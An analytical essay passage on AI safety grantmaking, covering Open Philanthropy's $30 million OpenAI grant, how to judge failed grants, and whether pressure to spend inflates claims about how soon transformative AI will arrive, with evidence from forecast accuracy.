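The most disputed grant in the field went to OpenAI, which later became enormously successful. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, far more than it had given any other group working on AI risk (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this influence over safety and governance. It also thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, which has proved an excellent forecast.

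The attempt to influence OpenAI through the grant went less well. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Critics also say the grant made OpenAI look more safety-minded than it was and helped it develop more powerful AI.

In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had discussed Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI with Karnofsky defended it. They argued that OpenAI would have started without the grant and would probably have raised money elsewhere a bit sooner. Another commenter replied that research is partly luck, as if each $1 million bought a 1% chance of a breakthrough that attracts investors.

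How much the grant mattered then depends on how much other money OpenAI had. The $30 million would give it a 26% chance of a breakthrough if it had no other money, raise the chance from 63% to 73% if it already had $100 million, and make almost no difference if it already had $1 billion. OpenAI's first backers had talked of giving up to $1 billion, but it spent only about $32 million in 2017, so the grant's $10 million a year may have mattered more than the grant's defender thought.

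The process is easier to criticise than the outcome. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two of its advisers who were researchers at OpenAI, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them. It was right to disclose these ties, but they made an outside check more valuable. Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant in depth after three years and consider renewing it. It doesn't seem to have published a review, although the grant would have been an ideal case to learn from.

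Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI deliberately and explained why, so the grant isn't evidence that more money lowers standards. But it shows that an ambitious grant can go more badly wrong than the missing video game did, by helping to build something the funder can't control.

### When a high failure rate is a fault

Failures alone reveal little about a funder. Compare three funders that each make ten equally expensive grants:

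| Funder | Successes | Good done by each | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Ambitious | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Careless | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The ambitious and careless funders both fail eight times out of ten and differ only in the size of their successes. Big successes may be so rare that an excellent funder has none for a while. If each grant has a 5% chance of a huge success, a funder that makes ten grants has a 60% chance of getting none. It would need 59 grants to be 95% sure of at least one. Coefficient's technical team makes more than 200 grants a year and could learn from its record fairly quickly, but a small fund might need years to do the same.

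Funders can too easily excuse failed grants by saying that they take big risks. A commenter on *Review of past grants* suggested that funders say in advance which grants are long shots, so that they can't later claim every failure was one. The commenter also proposed spending about 2% of grant money on outside evaluators. For a fund that gives $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 over three years, enough to pay somebody competent for several months.

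Some failures are the funder's fault, however ambitious the plan was. The funder should have noticed if an applicant had no record of caring about the problem, if a plan had grown to fit the budget, or if a new group could only hire by weakening a better one. It should also notice when a project has stopped producing anything, which it can do without waiting years to learn whether the work made AI safer. For the game, asking to see a playable version after six months would have been enough.

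## Whether pressure to spend inflates claims of urgency

A funder will find it much harder to notice that it has become too sure dangerous AI is near than to notice that a studio never finished its video game, because the date it fears is still years away and most of the people it talks to agree with it.

The worry is that pressure to spend leads people to claim more urgency than the evidence supports. When a funder has to give out a lot of money quickly, applicants gain by saying that the danger is near, and the funder gains by believing them, because a near danger justifies the spending.

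Pressure to spend inflates claims of urgency only if applicants who sound urgent do better than others, people respond to that incentive, and their claims go beyond the evidence. The first condition is plausible. Coefficient Giving's staff page *Ryan Fugate* lists Fugate as working on "Short Timelines Special Projects", and a team with that name will naturally prefer plans that matter within a few years. Preparing for short timelines is sensible, but applicants can also read the page and infer that preference. Funders also have some reason to sound urgent when they recruit grantmakers. It is harder to establish whether people respond to these incentives, and by how much.

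### Lying, motivated reasoning and selection

An applicant who privately expects transformative AI in 2045 might write 2030 on the form, which is a lie, like feigning commitment to a cause. Another applicant might sincerely come to expect it in 2030 after reading the arguments for short timelines less critically than the arguments against them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Or the funder might pick people who already expected it in 2030, without anyone changing their mind.

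This last effect, selection, can be large even if everyone is honest. Suppose that half of 100 researchers expect transformative AI within five years and the other half expect it in about twenty. A funder supports 20 from the first half and five from the second, so 80% of its grantees expect transformative AI within five years, compared with 50% of researchers overall. If the funder then treats its grantees' forecasts as independent evidence, it will become more confident in short timelines because of whom it chose to fund.

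Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the broader complaint that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If so, the problem is worse, because people who share friends and reading lists tend to make similar forecasts. Selection is probably the biggest of the three effects, and the most innocent. Someone who thinks advanced AI is forty years away has little reason to apply for an AI safety grant.

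There is decent evidence from other fields that money affects honest people's judgement. Behavioral Scientist's *An Extraordinary Story for the U.S. Supreme Court* describes a comparison in which doctors at hospitals that offered them extra pay were significantly more likely to recommend back surgery and caesarean sections than doctors at hospitals that didn't. The article adds that people are bad at judging whether they are biased.

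Self-interest may also bias the people who hand out money. In *What's It To Me?*, more than 200 participants judged hypothetical conflicts of interest in academic research. The experimenters led some to believe they had a small personal interest in letting the research go ahead, and this affected their judgements. A grantmaker whose job is to give away $30 million has a much larger interest in finding projects to fund.

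However, in an online study of more than 1,800 Americans, financial incentives didn't distort people's factual beliefs, but thinking about moral values did, in ways that depended on their politics. If that result applies to AI safety, funders should worry less about the size of their grants and more about how strongly people in the field already feel.

### Rosenfeld's warning

The best-known statement of the problem appeared seven months before FTX collapsed. In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) argued that people once had to give up money and face some social awkwardness to join EA, so most of those who joined had thought hard about it, whereas by 2022 they could make money by joining. He described a first-year student who reads a free book, starts a longtermist group, and then gets paid for the work and flown to conferences. The example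 raises the question of how much time that student will spend looking for flaws in longtermism.

Rosenfeld had spoken to several organisers who weren't convinced by longtermism but followed the money anyway. He had also heard people discuss, perhaps jokingly, whether to pretend to be in EA for a free trip. He briefly cited two psychology studies, one finding that financial incentives can significantly change people's moral judgements and the other that people hold evidence for and against their views to different standards.

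Rosenfeld thought longtermism was especially vulnerable because it combined the most money with the most complicated philosophy and the weakest feedback on whether anything was working. He said people who live on EA money may find it harder to publish criticism like his. His post doesn't discuss AI timelines, but the same reasoning applies to them, since believing AI is near can also bring people money. He also thought the spending was probably very good overall and wasn't sure that much needed to change.

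Many of the comments were about the impression that lavish spending gives. One person said that EA's old reluctance to spend money had made them doubt that its members took their ideals seriously. Generous pay doesn't attract only opportunists. When Ben West was hiring, more candidates asked him why such important work didn't pay far above market rates than asked why it paid so much.

A student choosing a summer internship found it hard to ignore that one paid £11,000 more than the alternatives. A commenter called Larks replied that the pay should influence the student, because it carries information about what donors think is important. Someone else pointed out that this information is only as good as the judgement of a few big grantmakers. Larks has a point, but the information only passes from funders to students. If students adopt a funder's view because of what it pays for, and the funder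 then takes comfort from how many students agree, nobody has checked whether the view is right.

Another commenter complained that Rosenfeld relied on anecdotes, and asked for a proper survey. Trevor Levin had a small one, in which eighteen people at a Harvard EA retreat rated how uncomfortable the spending made them. The average was 3.1 out of 10. Levin acknowledged that the respondents had accepted a free trip. The survey also measured only discomfort, so it can't show whether the trip changed what anyone believed.

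Rosenfeld now has a lot of influence over how fast Coefficient Giving makes grants. His profile on the same forum and his Coefficient staff page, both titled *George Rosenfeld*, list him as deputy director for global catastrophic risks. He joined in March 2024 and oversees the technical AI safety team. So one of the two people who led Coefficient's effort to speed up its grants had already written the standard warning about how easy money affects people's judgement. This is mildly reassuring, although knowing about the bias doesn't make him immune to it.

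### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI alignment, made a harsher accusation in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an unnamed organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove.

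Much of her argument is historical. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, and many people already considered it a failure by 2013. In the 1980s a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers frightened Americans into funding their own research. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to get government money.

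Taylor also thought AI researchers discouraged sceptics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the field in 1965, colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. More recently, researchers told the critic Gary Marcus to offer his own solutions, or to make his case at scientific conferences instead of in the New Yorker. If sceptics have to keep quiet until they can build something better, the public will mostly hear from optimists.

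Taylor didn't think most of these people were consciously lying, and the replies criticised her use of the word "scam" for that reason. Scott Alexander objected that she was blurring the difference between fraud and honest bias. He thought she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. He also said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at non-profits, so it didn't matter much if technology executives exaggerated. Another commenter answered that non-profits have even more to gain, because a think tank becomes more valuable when people believe a new technology is dangerous and want advice about it.

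Some readers thought the bias was toward long timelines instead. In 2019 long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers. Those who remembered the "AI winters", when disappointment with AI led to funding cuts, feared that hype would cause another.

The argument about secrecy was more productive. One commenter said that physicists once had good reasons not to discuss openly whether nuclear weapons were possible. Another proposed, as a compromise, that an organisation publish its forecast with the reasons it can share, and say how much of its confidence comes from reasons it is withholding. Outsiders could then decide how much to discount the undisclosed reasons, and the same rule would be a good one for grant applications.

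Taylor's examples show that exaggeration sometimes attracts money, but not how often, because she didn't count the exaggerated projects that got nothing. None of her examples is a philanthropic grant for AI safety. Later events have also counted against her scepticism. She wrote that her essay would have been very different, or wouldn't exist, if she had found merit in the technical arguments that AGI was near. Six years later, a commenter who had also been sceptical admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects and said the boosters had got the direction right, whatever their incentives were.

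### How to tell inflation from honest alarm

People with something to gain may still be right, so it isn't enough to point out that they gain. The three explanations do predict different things, though:

| Comparison | If people lie | If they reason from motives | If funders select believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public estimates | Differ | Match | Match |
| Grantees and people with no grant at stake | Grantees more alarmed | Grantees more alarmed | Grantees more alarmed |
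| The same person before and after funding changes | Public estimate changes | Both estimates change, perhaps slowly | No change |

An anonymous survey could reveal people who knowingly exaggerate urgency, but not those who have talked themselves into a convenient belief. The nearest thing to evidence is Olvera's impression, as a member of the effective altruism movement, that many members, even in AI safety, don't share the loudest public alarm (*Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, 2026). If she is right, the public hears more alarm than the typical member feels. That could happen without anyone lying, since alarmed people have more reason to speak up.

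A funder can compare an applicant's dates with predictions from forecasters who have no grant at stake, and AI has recently made such predictions much cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Hiring a team of human superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas a funder could now ask an AI forecaster about every date in an application. But nobody yet knows how well these systems do on less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if another event happened first. Many of the underlying models are also built by companies that profit from excitement about AI, so a funder should still check a forecaster's record.

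A forecast can be checked only if it is specific enough. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who thought one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. That prediction can be checked by 2028. It also quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. It is hard to say what would prove this wrong. Funders who want to discourage inflated urgency could ask applicants for predictions as specific as Roose's.

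They should also ask for probabilities, because a plan can make its author seem more alarmed than they are. A funder may put only a 20% chance on transformative AI within three years and still spend half its money preparing for it, because others would have less time to work on the problem in that case. One commenter on Taylor's essay cited a paper by Cotton-Barratt that makes a similar argument. Anyone looking only at the funder's grants would wrongly conclude that it thought transformative AI would probably arrive within three years.

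Changes in AI forecasts over time are hard to interpret as evidence that pressure to spend inflates claims of urgency. *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a forum post, shares Toner's account of how much expectations have moved. Human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim, she writes, and in 2016 one author wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Funding for AI safety has grown enormously since then, but so have the abilities of AI systems, which are a good reason to revise a forecast.

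The 2022 crash looks like a better test, though an imperfect one. If pressure to spend inflates claims of urgency, people who relied on FTX money should have sounded less alarmed once it was gone. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, which gave everyone a reason to expect AI sooner.

A fair test would compare researchers who depended on FTX with similar researchers on university salaries. Here is an invented result:

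| Average stated time until transformative AI | Before the crash | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who relied on FTX | 10 years | 9 years |
| Similar researchers on university salaries | 15 years | 10 years |

Both groups have shortened their timelines, and the gap between them has shrunk from five years to one. That would suggest the money had been making the first group sound more urgent. If the gap had stayed at five years, selection would be the better explanation.

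Scarce money complicates this test, because applicants compete harder for it and may exaggerate more. Stated urgency should have fallen after the crash if funders' pressure to spend was inflating it, but risen if competition between applicants was. The LTFF received applications both before and after November 2022, so its old files would be a good place to look.

### What happened to the forecasts

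There is much better evidence on accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress, including several of his own:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
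| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

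The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, was nearly 28 years out. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of managing this by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

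People with a larger stake in AI did forecast faster progress, as the urgency hypothesis predicts. But the groups with the smallest stake made the least accurate predictions. People who work on AI also know more about it, and the accuracy scores can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of having a stake.

Todd's headline is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was mostly good. It was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the test of cyberattack skills. Forecasting less than a year ahead is easier, which may explain part of the difference. Some alarming forecasts have also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a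 widely read scenario of rapid AI takeoff. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Todd also has a stake in the answer. He has spent years encouraging people to work on AI risk, and critics had accused him of falling for hype in an earlier article. But he published his own misses along with everyone else's, and anyone can check the benchmark scores.

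The results count heavily against the idea that the field as a whole has exaggerated how fast AI is improving, but they don't show that incentives had no effect. Suppose the evidence available in 2025 justified a forecast of 30% on some test, grant applicants said 45% because alarming forecasts attract funding, and the real score turned out to be 90%. The applicants would have inflated their forecast by half and still been far too cautious. By luck, their bias would even have made them more accurate than an unbiased forecaster. Accuracy reflects all of a forecaster's errors combined, so a larger error in the opposite direction can easily mask one caused by money.

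Todd's test scores also don't measure how likely AI is to kill people or how much a $5 million grant would help, which are the claims a funder most needs to check. Someone can be right that AI will soon do a mathematician's job and still exaggerate either one. A funder who has read the scores should be slower to dismiss a short timeline as hype, but just as demanding about why a particular project would make a difference.

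### Reasons to sound less urgent

Claiming urgency doesn't always help an applicant. A claim that transformative AI is two years away is an argument against funding a project that needs three years to produce anything. Donors may also disbelieve the claim, or decide that it is too late to help and give to another cause, such as malaria nets.

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but only sped it up. He also thinks their forecasts were far off, which is hard to reconcile with how much most forecasters underestimated progress. But he could be right that the warnings sped AI up, since a true warning that AGI is near can make investors rush in just as effectively as a false one.

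Long timelines suit many organisations. A university centre that wants an endowment needs donors to think it will still matter in 2045. So does a programme that introduces school pupils to AI safety, because the pupils won't finish their training for many years. For other groups the date hardly matters. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, writes in *Enough about AI timelines* that most updates to timelines shouldn't change what people do if they have a strong plan. The same post says a good estimate can be worth making partly "as a tool for outreach", acknowledging that dates also help to persuade people.

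So whether applicants gain by overstating or understating urgency depends on what they are proposing. A forecast deserves more trust when it weakens the forecaster's own case for funding, such as a short timeline from someone who runs a four-year doctoral programme, or a long one from someone who wants emergency funding. Funders could also ask every applicant what they would do if transformative AI arrived in three years, and what they would do if it took fifteen. An applicant with a good answer to both has much less reason to exaggerate, provided the funder does support work that only makes sense on the longer timeline.
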